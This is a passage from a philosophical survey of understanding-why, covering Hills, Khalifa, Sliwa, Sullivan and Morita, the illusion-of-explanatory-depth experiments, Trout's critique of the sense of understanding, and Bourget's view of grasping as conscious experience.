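Hills's abilities all result in a thought or an explanation, but *Explanation, understanding, and control* (Smith, 2014) connects understanding with action. For Smith, to understand why something is so, a person must mentally represent a successful explanation of it and be able to use that representation to form rational intentions across a range of conceivable conditions. An electrician who understands the house fire can form a sensible plan to fit a fuse or replace the old cable. The boy might resolve never to touch a light switch again, but that wouldn't have prevented the fire. Nobody can steer a comet, but an astronomer who understood its path could make sensible plans for steering it if somebody built a machine to do so.

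It follows that something with no intentions can't understand why anything happens, no matter how well it answers questions. Whether this restriction is reasonable depends on what intentions add. Suppose a woman is so depressed that she can't form any plans, but she can still say exactly what each repair to the wiring would do. She seems to understand the fire well. We could reply that she would be able to form plans if she wanted anything, but then what she has now is an inferential ability, the ability to work out what would follow from each repair.

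In an example from Dishaw, a hedge fund manager is considering whether to buy the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and then raise the price. He knows that this would be wrong and can explain why: the people who could no longer afford the medicine could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. But he doesn't treat the fact that it's wrong as a reason not to do it, and he buys the rights and raises the price.

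The ruthless manager can presumably pass all six of Hills's tests, and he can certainly form rational intentions, since his plan is one. Dishaw compares him with a weak-willed manager, who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price and then does it anyway. The ruthless manager hasn't drawn that conclusion, so his failing is partly one of understanding and not just a lack of concern. But Dishaw grants that he understands *why* raising the price would be wrong. The example therefore fits well with Hills's six abilities as an account of understanding-why, and is a counterexample only to the claim that they are all there is to moral understanding.

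### Whether the abilities are the grasp

Hills (2015) writes that grasping why giving to charity is good "involves having a set of abilities". This wording allows that grasping also involves something else, or that grasping produces the abilities. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, takes Hills to make the stronger claim that the abilities constitute moral understanding. Sliwa objects that this is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-personal experience.

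A man whose business partner has cheated him might say that he only now understands why betrayal is wrong, though he could already explain why. He may now be better at recognizing betrayal, even in minor disloyalties, and Hills can account for that improvement. If he can't explain or infer anything new, it is less clear that he has gained any understanding.

A more general argument for distinguishing grasp from ability is that we use grasp to explain ability. A pupil can answer a strange question about the seesaw because she grasps why it balances. If grasping were just the ability to answer, this would seem to mean that she can answer because she can answer. But we often explain things by abilities and tendencies. When we hear that a glass broke because it was fragile, we learn that it didn't take a freak blow to break it. Similarly, when we hear that the pupil answered because she grasped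 why the seesaw balances, we learn that her answer wasn't a lucky guess. The glass also has a molecular structure that makes it fragile, and the pupil has something in her head that makes her able to answer, which Newman and Wilkenfeld tried to describe. Hills can agree that there must be something, but deny that it has to be the same in everyone who understands.

Christoph Kelp objects to views like this one by imagining an omniscient being that knows which claims follow from which but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. He thinks this being understands everything, and concludes that understanding can't require doing things with what one knows. However, Hills requires only that a person be *able* to do them. A being that never infers anything may still be able to, just as a person still knows how to swim while asleep. If the being really couldn't draw a conclusion, then in saying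 that it understands everything, Kelp assumes that knowing enough facts amounts to understanding, which Hills denies.

Block's table of conversations is a harder objection to answer. If having an ability just means giving the right response to whatever comes up, the table has all six abilities. Hills's comparison of grasping to holding a ball suggests a reason to exclude the table. A person holding a ball can do many things with that one object, and a person who grasps why eating meat is wrong uses one link between suffering and wrongness in all her answers. The table's entries share no such link. Hills could therefore require that all six abilities come from the thinker's hold on a single link. Her account would then have to address how the thinker arrives at her answers as well as what she can do, although it had seemed able to avoid questions of that kind.

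## The case that grasping is only good explanatory knowledge, 2012 to 2018

If Hills has to say how a thinker arrives at her answers, she needs a theory of how people come to hold explanations on good grounds, a problem philosophers of science have worked on for decades. Kareem Khalifa and Paulina Sliwa argued that such a theory is enough. On their view, what others call grasping is *explanatory knowledge*, meaning knowledge, based on good evidence, that one thing explains another. Emily Sullivan argued more narrowly that the abilities on Hills's list are an ordinary part of knowing facts.

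The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Christoph Kelp distinguished "manipulationists", who think understanding requires an ability to manipulate representations, from "explanationists", who think it is a matter of knowing or evaluating explanations. It adds that many philosophers seem to mix the two views. Sceptics about grasping find it hard to avoid mixing them.

### Khalifa's challenge

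In *Inaugurating Understanding or Repackaging Explanation?*, Khalifa (2012) examined the three accounts of understanding he considered most developed: Grimm's, de Regt's, and the one de Regt wrote with Dieks. He argued that philosophers could replace all three with older ideas about explanation and lose nothing.

He offered a deliberately plain alternative, which Khalifa, in *EMU Defended*, later restated in reply to Newman. A person understands why p if and only if there is some q such that she knows that q explains p. That takes three pieces of knowledge:

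1. that q is true,
2. that p is true, and
3. of some link, that it is the correct explanatory link between q and p.

In the house fire case, she has to know that the wiring was faulty, that the house burned down, and that the wiring led to the fire by, say, a damaged wire overheating next to dry timber.

Khalifa's argument is mostly about the burden of proof. When someone claims a discovery about understanding, he checks whether theorists of explanation had already made it. De Regt had argued that scientists need skill to use an explanation of Hempel's kind. Khalifa replied that such an explanation is a deductive argument, so De Regt's claim amounts to saying that people need to be able to deduce in order to use one. He questioned whether we need a theory of understanding to tell us that.

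Newman replied by contrasting his small daughter, who can only repeat an explanation of how planes fly, with students who see that it also covers a hang-glider. He thought the girl and the students knew the same proposition. Khalifa answers, first, that the students know more explanations, since they also know why the hang-glider flies, and "the more that one can explain, the more one understands". Second, he says they know the link between air pressure and flight in more detail. The girl knows that air pressure has something to do with it, while the students know which features of the wing and the air are responsible, and anyone could write that down as a further proposition.

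The answer about detail has some merit, but it doesn't explain what Strevens's character lacks when she knows that Newton's laws entail Kepler's without seeing how. If someone read her the whole derivation and she took each line on trust, she would know the entailment in as much detail as any physicist and still not see why it holds.

Khalifa can say that she is missing an ability, because he accepts that understanding involves abilities. He holds that they are "nothing over and above the reliable cognitive abilities involved in knowing a correct explanation". Whether this reply works depends on which abilities those are.

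### Telling good explanations from bad ones

Khalifa (2013), in *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*, names one. His argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who understands why something happened has a true belief that one thing explains another.
2. That belief comes from reliable cognitive abilities.
3. Abilities that reliably produce true beliefs about explanations must include the ability to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones.
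4. So understanding requires a reliable ability to evaluate explanations.

He proposes that this ability is an essential part of grasping, but allows that there may be other parts. He says the label doesn't matter to him, so readers can keep the word "grasping" for something else if they prefer.

An obvious objection is that people can get reliable beliefs about explanations by choosing reliable informants. In reply, Khalifa imagines two people at a house fire where some of the bystanders are partygoers dressed as firefighters. Tommy can tell the real firefighters from the fake ones but can't tell a correct explanation of the fire from an incorrect one, so he would believe even a nonsensical explanation from a real firefighter. Mira can't tell who is a firefighter, but she recognises the correct explanation whoever offers it. Khalifa thinks Mira clearly understands why the house burned down,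 but finds it at least doubtful that Tommy does.

That seems right, and it helps with the boy in the burned house, who would presumably have believed his parent about a witch as readily as about the wiring. But to reject a bogus explanation, Mira needs more than a talent for evaluation. She must also have some idea of what each possible cause would have done to the house. The example doesn't separate this knowledge from her skill at evaluating explanations, so it can't show which of them gives her understanding.

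### Three stages in a burned house

In his 2017 book, Khalifa divides the evaluation of explanations into three stages. An investigator considers several plausible explanations, compares them using the best available methods and evidence, and forms a belief that reflects the comparison. An example from Khalifa's 2013 paper, about a firefighter called Fiona, shows how these stages work and how they can go wrong.

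Suppose Fiona starts by considering arson, a dropped cigarette and a faulty breaker box (the panel of switches that cuts off the current when a circuit overloads). She doesn't have to consider witches, because they aren't plausible. She then compares the three by asking what each would have left behind:

| Possible explanation | What it would have left behind | What Fiona finds |
|---|---|---|
| Arson with petrol | Traces of petrol on the floor | No petrol |
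| A dropped cigarette | The worst burning around the sofa | A sofa scorched on one side only |
| A faulty breaker box | Burn marks spreading out from the box | Burn marks spreading out from the box |

She eliminates arson and the cigarette, and concludes that the breaker box caused the fire.

Fiona is right that the box caused the fire. But in Khalifa's story, a grounding wire happened to short at the same moment. The short had nothing to do with the fire, but if it had caused the fire, it would have left exactly the same evidence. Fiona never considered the wire, but her colleague Keisha did, so Keisha believes only that either the box or the wire caused the fire. Khalifa says that Keisha is clearly the more reliable evaluator, and that the only difference seems to be that she considered an additional plausible explanation.

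Keisha evaluates explanations better than Fiona does, but her caution leaves her with no belief about which explanation is correct, and Khalifa requires such a belief for understanding. She needs evidence that would distinguish between the two rival explanations, such as a neighbour's video of where the smoke first appeared.

Khalifa thinks controlled experiments are the best way to get such evidence, because scientists design them to exclude rival explanations. He reads Woodward's conditions on an intervention the same way. The mother who moves her son along the seesaw must avoid leaning on the plank, to exclude the explanation that her own weight tipped it.

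### Knowing more of the web

In the 2017 book, Khalifa also ranks people by how well they understand. He calls the set of correct explanations of something, together with the relations between them, its *explanatory nexus*. One person can know more of the nexus than another by knowing more explanations, more important ones, or more detail about them. The electrician who can say why the breaker failed to cut the current, and why a wire carrying too much current gets hot, knows more of it than the homeowner who has heard only about the box.

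People's understanding also improves as the way they know this information becomes more like a scientist's. Khalifa defines scientific knowledge of an explanation as belief in it that is the "safe" result of the three stages, meaning that a belief formed in that way could not easily have been false. Galli (2023) points out that two people can therefore have the same explanatory information and still differ in how well they understand. For example, a journalist who has copied out the investigators' report has all their conclusions but did not reach them by comparing rival explanations, as the investigators did.

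This approach neatly places the boy, the cook and the chemist on one scale. Its weakness is that people can be good at weighing the evidence for an explanation but bad at following how the explanation works, or the reverse.

Suppose a statistician runs a large trial of a headache pill. A coin toss decides who gets the pill and who gets a dummy, and nobody knows which they have taken. More of the people who took the pill recover. She has ruled out chance, expectation and differences between the groups, so her belief that the pill relieved their headaches is very well founded, but she has no idea how it did so. Now suppose a reader has followed Boltzmann's account of gases and sees that faster molecules must hit the walls harder and more often. He has never heard any evidence that molecules exist, and he couldn't have argued against a chemist of 1800 who thought that heat was a fluid. Yet he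 seems to have a better grasp of why heated gas presses harder than she has of why the headaches went away.

Khalifa can say that the statistician falls short because she knows only a small part of the nexus. The reader is harder for him to explain. He could answer that his topic in 2013 was "exemplary" understanding, the kind typical of established science, and that students in ordinary contexts need much less. That may be so, but the reader still has something that a person who had merely memorised Boltzmann's picture would lack, even though neither has weighed any rival explanations. Evaluation is a very good account of how people ought to come to believe an explanation, but a less convincing one of what they do when they follow it.

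### Sliwa on what the child doesn't know

Sliwa (2015), in *Understanding and Knowing*, makes no special mention of evaluation. She claims that knowing is both necessary and sufficient for understanding, so that a person understands why something is so if and only if she knows why it is so. The fire case looks like a counterexample, and she breaks the argument from it into four premises:

1. The parent and the child both know that the house burned down because of faulty wiring.
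2. If they both know this, they have the same propositional knowledge about why it burned down.
3. If they have the same propositional knowledge about why it burned down, they both know why it did.
4. The parent understands why it burned down, and the child doesn't.

If all four are true, knowing why isn't enough for understanding why. Sliwa denies that the parent and the child have the same propositional knowledge.

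Sliwa says that the difference between the parent's understanding and the child's is simply a difference in what they know. The parent already knows that people burn down their own houses for the insurance money and fall asleep with lit cigarettes, and that frayed cables give off sparks. So when the fire officer says "faulty wiring", the parent can rule out arson, the cigarette, the candle and the electric heater, and can go on to wonder whether the insulation had frayed. The child may distinguish only between fires that somebody starts on purpose and fires that just happen, so he learns from the same words that nobody started this one on purpose.

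Sliwa accepts the implication that the child understands a little, provided that he really knows the wiring was to blame. If the words mean nothing to him, she thinks, as Grimm suspected, that he doesn't know why the house burned down either.

Sliwa also has to explain why it sounds natural to say that John knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, which should be a contradiction if knowing why and understanding why are the same. She suggests that "knows why" can mean merely that John knows some sentence to be true. She also argues that if John doesn't understand why the house burned down, we can infer that there is something about the fire he doesn't know. This wouldn't follow, she says, if he lacked only a grasp of facts he already knew. But hardly anyone knows everything about a fire, so the conclusion would nearly always be true, whatever kept John from understanding.

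#### More of what?

According to Palmira's *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, Sliwa holds that a person understands why something is so if and only if she has a *sufficient amount* of knowledge why it is so. Palmira argues that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Whether or not Palmira is right, the question of how to measure the amount remains, and Sliwa leaves it open. Counting facts would not work, because someone who catalogued every scrap of ash after a house fire would know thousands of facts about the fire and might have no idea why it started.

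The facts could all be relevant and still not help. Suppose the boy memorises and can recite everything his parent knows about cables, sparks and insulation. If he can't use any of it to say whether a new fuse would have saved the house, he seems no better off than before. Sliwa would presumably answer that he has memorised sentences without knowing what they say. That is plausible, but she would then be judging whether he *knows* the facts, as opposed to the sentences, by whether he can do anything with them.

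Another difficulty comes from how Sliwa describes what the parent learns. She mentions, without committing herself to it, the idea that we can represent a piece of information by the possibilities it rules out. This works well for fires but badly for Strevens's character, because Newton's laws and the background conditions cannot hold while Kepler's laws fail. Anyone who knows that Newton's laws and the background conditions hold has therefore already ruled out every possibility in which Kepler's laws are false. Seeing how the derivation goes rules out nothing further, so on this view a physicist who sees it learns nothing new. Sliwa would need a finer-grained way of representing information to say what the physicist has gained.

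### Sullivan on know-how

Hills had described her six abilities as a kind of know-how, and others had concluded that understanding isn't knowledge of facts. In *Understanding: not know-how*, Sullivan argues that they conflated several things we call "abilities".

A beginner at a potter's wheel might produce a vase by luck, but she doesn't have the ability to make vases. A potter who does have it will usually succeed even when there are air bubbles in the clay. Sullivan is interested only in reliable abilities like the potter's, and she distinguishes three kinds:

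- *Functional* abilities work without any decision on our part, like seeing that a traffic light is red or understanding a spoken sentence.
- *Judgmental* abilities involve weighing things up, as a good detective does when she decides which witnesses to trust.
- *Embodied* abilities involve handling physical objects, like centring clay on a wheel. No number of instructional videos will guarantee that you can do it.

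People need functional and judgmental abilities to know plain facts, and nobody concludes from this that those facts aren't propositions. Only embodied abilities raise the old question of whether know-how differs in kind from knowledge of facts. If the abilities Hills describes are all functional or judgmental, they give us no reason to think that understanding is know-how.

Sullivan goes through the list with her own version of the fire, in which old 9-volt batteries spark in a cardboard box. The homeowner's young daughter can follow an explanation of this if she understands the words, and she can explain it simply to a friend by saying that these batteries are made differently from the ones in the TV remote and sometimes spark. Drawing a conclusion from a reason is making a judgment, as the detective does. A reliable ability also covers similar cases, since it already works in slightly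 different circumstances. If the girl's father knows that the batteries set fire to the cardboard, he can also say that they would have set fire to newspaper.

Sullivan's definition of embodied ability makes it too easy to conclude that Hills's abilities aren't know-how. Chess players and people who do long sums in their heads clearly have know-how, and they don't need to touch anything. If know-how can be purely mental, showing that Hills's abilities aren't manual doesn't show that they aren't know-how. Sullivan does consider mathematics, and compares a complicated proof to counting to ten. Someone who knows that 2 comes after 1, that 3 comes after 2, and so on, could hardly fail to work out that 6 comes before 7. But a child may be able to recite the numbers and still have to start again from 1 to find out what comes before 7.

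She agrees with Hills that the abilities are part of understanding. She leaves open whether grasping is a different attitude from believing, and whether what we grasp is a proposition. Someone could therefore accept everything she says and still think that there is more to grasping than knowing.

### Abilities used and abilities gained

Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, thinks that Sullivan confuses the abilities people use to gain knowledge with the abilities they acquire when they understand. In his example, a student called Alice reads in a chemistry textbook that ammonia molecules are polar (slightly negative on one side and slightly positive on the other) because they are shaped like a pyramid. Alice has used her judgment to check that the textbook is reliable, and she now knows why ammonia is polar. She can infer that the textbook's claim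 is true, but she may be unable to infer the polarity from the shape.

Morita tests her with a question that the book doesn't answer: what if the molecule were a flat triangle, with the nitrogen atom in the middle and a hydrogen atom at each corner? The nitrogen pulls electrons towards itself along each of the three bonds. Call the strength of each pull d. In the flat triangle, the bonds lie 120 degrees apart, so along the line of any one of them the pulls add up to

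d + d cos 120° + d cos 120° = d − d/2 − d/2 = 0.

If the hydrogens were spaced evenly around the nitrogen, the pulls would cancel and the molecule wouldn't be polar. In the real molecule, the three hydrogens sit to one side of the nitrogen, so the pulls can't cancel. If Alice sees this, she can also work out that water is polar when told that its molecule is bent. If she can work out neither result, Morita says, she knows the cause without understanding why the molecule is polar.

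Morita deals in a similar way with Xingming Hu, who argued that simply knowing a cause already requires being able to answer some what-if questions. In Hu's example, a girl who can't say what would have happened if she hadn't pushed her toy car doesn't know that it is moving because she pushed it. Morita agrees, but he thinks this shows only that she has to understand the word "because". You can answer some of these questions without knowing the cause. For example, you can be confident that a crash near the station this morning would have happened even if your cat hadn't sat on your keyboard.

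So Morita looks for deeper questions. A student who learns that typhoons in the northern hemisphere turn anticlockwise because of the earth's rotation can easily say what would happen if the earth didn't rotate. A deeper question is whether the rotation also determines which way draining bathwater turns. The student should see that it doesn't. A typhoon draws in air for days, but the earth turns only 360/1,440 = 0.25 degrees a minute, which is too little to matter to a bath that empties in two or three minutes.

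The distinction between using an ability and gaining one is a fair criticism of Sullivan, because the detective's skill at choosing witnesses gives her no knowledge of batteries. It is a weaker reply to Sliwa, who could say that Alice just hasn't learned that the nitrogen pulls on electrons, or that equal pulls in balanced directions cancel. Morita's complaint about the batteries can be answered the same way. He asks how anyone could infer, from the fact that 9-volt batteries started the fire, that AA batteries wouldn't have. Nobody could from that fact alone, but the daughter may well be able to if she also learns that a 9-volt battery has both terminals side by side on top, where a stray piece of metal can easily connect them, while an AA battery has one at each end.

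Morita concedes that if Alice and Bob started with the same knowledge and read the same page, and only Bob understood it, then Bob must already have had some ability that Alice lacked, but he doesn't say what that ability was.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Much of the disagreement between Hills and Sliwa is about what the word "know" should mean. Both would say that a boy who can recite facts about wiring but can't use them doesn't understand the fire. Hills would say that he has the knowledge but lacks the grasp, while Sliwa would say that he doesn't really have the knowledge. Sliwa can also agree with Strevens that you must grasp a correct explanation and not just possess it, if "possessing" only means having heard it and believed it.

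Khalifa's version is less of a rival to the ability account than it looks. To compare explanations, one asks what the evidence would have been if each were true. Fiona has to ask what would be on the floor if somebody had used petrol, and she has to answer a series of such what-if questions before she can eliminate any explanation. So the reliable evaluator already has much of the ability that Grimm and Hills require. Khalifa's answer to Newman also relies on this ability. The pupil with the seesaw equation can explain any of 741,321 arrangements, though she has probably considered only a dozen. She knows the other explanations only in the sense that she could produce them.

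This doesn't refute Khalifa, who said all along that knowledge involves abilities. His claim that understanding takes no *special* ability is easier to believe about the seesaw than about Eleanor's moral judgments. Whether facts and general good sense are always enough for understanding is an open question.

There is also a disagreement about evidence. Someone who guessed the correct explanation could reason from it flawlessly, about this case and any other, and still lack explanatory knowledge. Khalifa and Sliwa therefore require more than reliable inference from an explanation, because they care how a person came to believe it, but they don't require any particular experience.

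Khalifa sees little need to explain the feeling of understanding. He observes that philosophers of science discuss causation and confirmation without worrying about what they feel like, and he doubts that understanding should be different. If an explanation is required, he says that the "aha!" feeling occurs when a person believes that she has explanatory knowledge, and that it misleads her when that belief is false. This account is not quite complete, because most of us have believed for years that we know why ice floats without continually feeling an "aha!". But it implies that the feeling can be no more trustworthy than people's opinions about how much they know.

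## Experiments on feeling that one understands, from 2002

Khalifa's view implies that the feeling of understanding is no more trustworthy than people's opinions about how much they know. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested those opinions in experiments published in 2002. Their participants tended to think they understood everyday devices much better than they did. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

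### Rating, explaining and rating again

Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including a can opener and a zipper. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Ylikoski adds that they gave a new rating after each task. Each time, they rated the understanding they had started with, so what they learned during the tasks shouldn't have raised their scores.

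Most people know that the key to a cylinder lock, the ordinary kind on a front door, has to fit and that turning it draws back the bolt. Fewer know that a row of spring-loaded pins, each cut in two, stops the cylinder from turning, or that the right key lifts the pins until the cut in each pin lines up with the cylinder's edge. Someone who knows this can work out how a burglar opens the lock without a key. Without knowing it, a person may still feel sure that she understands locks until she has to write down what the key does.

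Ratings fell sharply during the experiment, and Ylikoski reports that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. But people overestimated their knowledge less for facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of films. If people were merely boastful, or if any writing task made them modest, their ratings for cooking pasta should have fallen just as far.

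The comparison also helps to answer a worry about regression to the mean, since regression should affect ratings of film plots too. People who happen to give an unusually high first rating will tend to give a more ordinary second one, whatever they have learned in between. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* mentions this problem in connection with the related finding that most non-experts overestimate their skills.

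Keil suggested several reasons why people misjudge how well they understand mechanisms in particular. When a device is in front of you, you can see much of how it works, and you may mistake what you can see for what you remember. Knowing what a part does can also feel like knowing how it does it. A driver who knows that brakes stop the car may assume she could also explain the brake lines and pads. It is also hard to check whether your explanation is complete if you don't know what a complete one would look like, whereas you can usually tell at once whether you remember the capital of Peru. And because people rarely have to explain how things work, they have few past failures to learn from. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they already know whatever a search engine or an AI could quickly tell them.

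Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied 48 children in each of three school grades and also found the illusion for devices in the second and fourth grades. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion, which suggests that the illusion is at least partly distinct from general overconfidence.

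A more ambitious claim has held up less well. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people became more moderate about political policies after trying to explain how they worked. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two later attempts to reproduce this work and records both as failures. People may well support a policy as strongly as before even after discovering that they can't explain it.

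### What the fall in ratings measures

The fall in ratings is a difference between two self-assessments, and people may not mean the same thing by "understand" in both. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works may only want to know how to connect a phone to it. Similarly, a participant might first rate her understanding of a lock highly because she can use one, then lower her rating because she can't describe the pins. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, also suggest that the two ratings may draw on different kinds of content.

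Rozenblit and Keil's training on the scale should have reduced this confusion. Even if some of it remained, participants who could use the lock would still have been wrong to conclude that they understood how it worked, including why the right key opens it.

Meyers and colleagues (2023) found, in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things. Explaining a zipper can't reveal a gap in someone's knowledge of how snow forms, so some of the drop in ratings in the original experiments may reflect a general loss of confidence. That loss could be sensible, since people who discover that they overestimated their understanding of zippers have some reason to suspect they have done the same with snow.

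Written explanations are also an imperfect measure of ability. Lipton's man with the orrery would write a poor essay about the planets and might then lower his rating even though he understood them. The question about the mechanism is a useful second check. Still, it is unlikely that most participants could have repaired or redesigned the devices but could not explain them in writing.

Keil's experiments were on ordinary people, but Ylikoski suspects that scientists have the illusion too. His reasons are that scientists think with the same minds as everyone else, that journals give them detailed instructions for reporting data but none for presenting explanations, and that often no expert has a correct answer they could compare with their own. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, says that laypeople's explanations are coarse and full of gaps, and that scientists may not be very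 different. He thinks science succeeds anyway because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand.

An incomplete explanation isn't enough to create an illusion of understanding. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that all scientific explanations are incomplete, and that scientists who try to prove their theories wrong will be aware of this. He recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before seeing the results. Building a formal model has much the same effect as Rozenblit and Keil's writing task, because it forces a scientist to state steps that she might otherwise skip.

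### Whether the feeling is any guide

The philosopher J. D. Trout reached a more general conclusion in the same year as Rozenblit and Keil. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), he argues that people accept explanations because they feel right, and that this feeling often comes from two biases that have little to do with truth. For example, the ancient physician Galen presumably found it satisfying to explain melancholy by black bile, though the explanation was false.

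The first is hindsight bias, which makes people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. When asked later to recall their estimates, the same people remembered them as more accurate than they had been. After three to six months, 84% of them showed this bias. Trout points out that anyone explaining an event is in the same position, because they already know how it turned out.

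He describes a trick to play on a colleague who finds psychology experiments obvious. You tell her that psychologists have shown that the more people are present when someone needs help, the more likely each of them is to help. After she explains why this was bound to be true, you tell her that the experiment found the opposite, so she was briefly satisfied by an explanation of something that doesn't happen.

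The second bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people about the most frequent causes of death in the United States and had them state the odds that their answers were right. Odds of 100 to 1 imply about one wrong answer in 101, but people who gave those odds were wrong 27% of the time. When people gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were still wrong 10 to 15% of the time.

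These figures show that people were far too confident, but the answers they were surest of were also more often right (85 to 90%, against 73%). Trout's evidence about causes of death is much too weak to support his claim that the sense of understanding isn't even positively correlated with the accuracy of an explanation. Rozenblit and Keil's main result has a similar limit. The average fall in ratings shows that people rate themselves too highly, but not whether those who give themselves a six explain locks better than those who give themselves a three.

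Ylikoski also objects that Trout cites no studies of explanation in particular and relies on a general bias towards overconfidence that other psychologists have since disputed. Keil's experiments have neither weakness, so they are better evidence for Trout's main point, that feeling you understand something doesn't mean you do.

Trout also argues that people can have abilities without feeling that they understand. In one kind of experiment, participants listened to words from different speakers over several days. They later recognised words faster and more accurately when a familiar speaker said them, although they believed they had been learning only the words. Trout counts this sensitivity to voices as a form of understanding. But Brandom's parrot has a similar sensitivity to red, so sensitivity to voices is weak evidence about understanding-why. A better example is an electrician who replaces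 a fuse while thinking about lunch. She understands what she is doing but need not feel anything about it.

#### A reward for explaining

In 1998, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik had viewed the feeling more favourably. She suggested that the satisfaction of an explanation rewards people for seeking explanations, much as orgasm encourages them to reproduce. Ylikoski agrees that the reward of satisfying curiosity motivates people to learn.

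Gopnik and Trout disagree less than it might seem. A false explanation can be as satisfying as a true one, just as sex can be enjoyable without producing a child. Gopnik's idea requires only that enjoying explanations leads people to better ones in the long run than they would otherwise find. Neither Trout's evidence nor the illusion of explanatory depth rules this out.

The feeling can do more harm when it leads people to stop looking. Trout worries that people who feel satisfied with an explanation will ignore better ones. Keil thinks we need a signal like this because nobody has time to understand everything fully. Someone who only wants to get through her front door loses nothing by feeling that she understands the lock, but a locksmith who stopped at the same point would not know enough to do the job.

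#### Other conscious states

The illusion is good evidence that grasp isn't the feeling of understanding, since people had the feeling about mechanisms they couldn't explain. But grasp could still be some other conscious state. Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated how well they understood a device, not what they experienced when they thought about its parts, so those who could explain it might have had an experience that the others lacked. David Bourget, who thinks that grasping is a conscious experience, can accept all these results, because experiencing a content differs from feeling that one understands it. To test his view, psychologists would need to detect that experience by some means other than ratings of understanding.

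### When people say that somebody else understands

People who aren't philosophers might not share philosophers' intuitions about the boy in the burned house. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2015), in *Depth and deference*, tested a similar case on 142 people in the United States. Some read about Richard, who has learned that general relativity explains some oddities in Mercury's orbit but can't answer any follow-up questions. Others read that he knows many facts about relativity and Mercury but has never connected them. Each participant then rated a statement that Richard either *knows* or *understands* why the orbit has these oddities.

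Participants were more willing to say that the first Richard knew why than that he understood why. They gave the second Richard low ratings for both. A third group read about a Richard who explained the orbit with coherent but false beliefs, and they also credited him with very little knowledge or understanding, so people don't treat a coherent explanation as enough for either.

In a second experiment, 99 people rated the knowledge and understanding of a student called Edward as he learned why the dinosaurs died out. On Monday, he has no idea. On Tuesday, he learns that an asteroid was responsible, but nothing more. He then learns that debris blocked the sunlight and stopped plants from growing, and eventually he can also explain why other asteroids didn't cause extinctions. Both ratings rose at every stage, but after Monday participants always rated his understanding lower than his knowledge.

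Wilkenfeld and colleagues think people demand more depth for understanding because they use the word to identify experts. In two further experiments, with 65 and 47 participants, they described characters who made an "X" appear on a computer screen by accidentally leaning on the keyboard. The characters ranged from someone who knew almost nothing about computers to someone who knew more than anyone else. Participants rated each character's knowledge and understanding of why the X appeared, and how useful the character would be for other purposes. The table gives the average correlations, where 1 would mean that two ratings rose and fell perfectly together.

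| What the character would be useful for | Correlation with "knows why" | Correlation with "understands why" |
|---|---|---|
| Saying how to make an X appear (third experiment) | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Helping with a technical problem (third experiment) | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Making an X appear, or advising on it (fourth experiment) | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Solving a computer problem, or advising on it (fourth experiment) | 0.62 | 0.72 |

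Knowledge and understanding predicted equally well whether a character could help with the X itself, but understanding better predicted whether the character could help with other computer problems. This fits the idea that people use "understands" to pick out experts, though Wilkenfeld and colleagues accept that a correlation can't establish what the word is for.

The researchers say that their results count against simply equating knowing why with understanding why, as Sliwa does. But Sliwa had already allowed that "knows why" can mean merely that someone knows a sentence to be true, and participants may have used it that way about the first Richard. The results also come from a select group of participants, because the researchers excluded 188 people from the first experiment, more than they kept, for not giving consent, not finishing or getting a question about the story wrong.

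The experiments can't show whether people judge understanding by the depth of a person's knowledge or by the ability to use it, because the stories change both at once. Edward learns more about the asteroid and can also answer more questions about it. To separate the two, the researchers would need a character who has memorised every detail of the extinction but can't use any of it to answer a new question. Hills would expect people to deny that this character understands.

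None of the stories mentions what it is like for Richard or Edward to think about planets or dinosaurs, yet participants still credited the best-informed characters with understanding. They evidently didn't need to be told about the characters' experience to do so. But they probably assumed that the characters, being people, were conscious, so we can't tell whether they would have given the same ratings to something that could answer just as well but that they believed felt nothing.

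## Grasp as conscious experience, from 2017

Some philosophers think that a system without conscious experience could not grasp anything, however well it answered questions. In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2015; published in a journal in 2017), Bourget argues that consciousness distinguishes grasping a claim from merely believing it. He defends a *phenomenal theory* of grasping and argues against the idea that grasping is a matter of inference.

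Bourget mainly discusses understanding *that* something is so, such as that smoking is dangerous. His theory is still relevant to understanding-why, because Strevens defines understanding-why in terms of understanding-that.

### The same beliefs, better grasped

Jane has smoked for over fifteen years. She knows all about the dangers from a government campaign but has never quit. Then a colleague who also smokes gets lung cancer, and Jane gives up for good. Bourget says she learned nothing that should have changed her mind, because she already knew that some of the smokers around her would probably get cancer. She had always believed that smoking was bad for her, but she grasped it only when her colleague got sick.

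He borrows his second case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned all the science of colour. In Bourget's version, she can't imagine colours. She knows that ripe tomatoes are red, but she doesn't grasp this until she leaves the room and sees something red.

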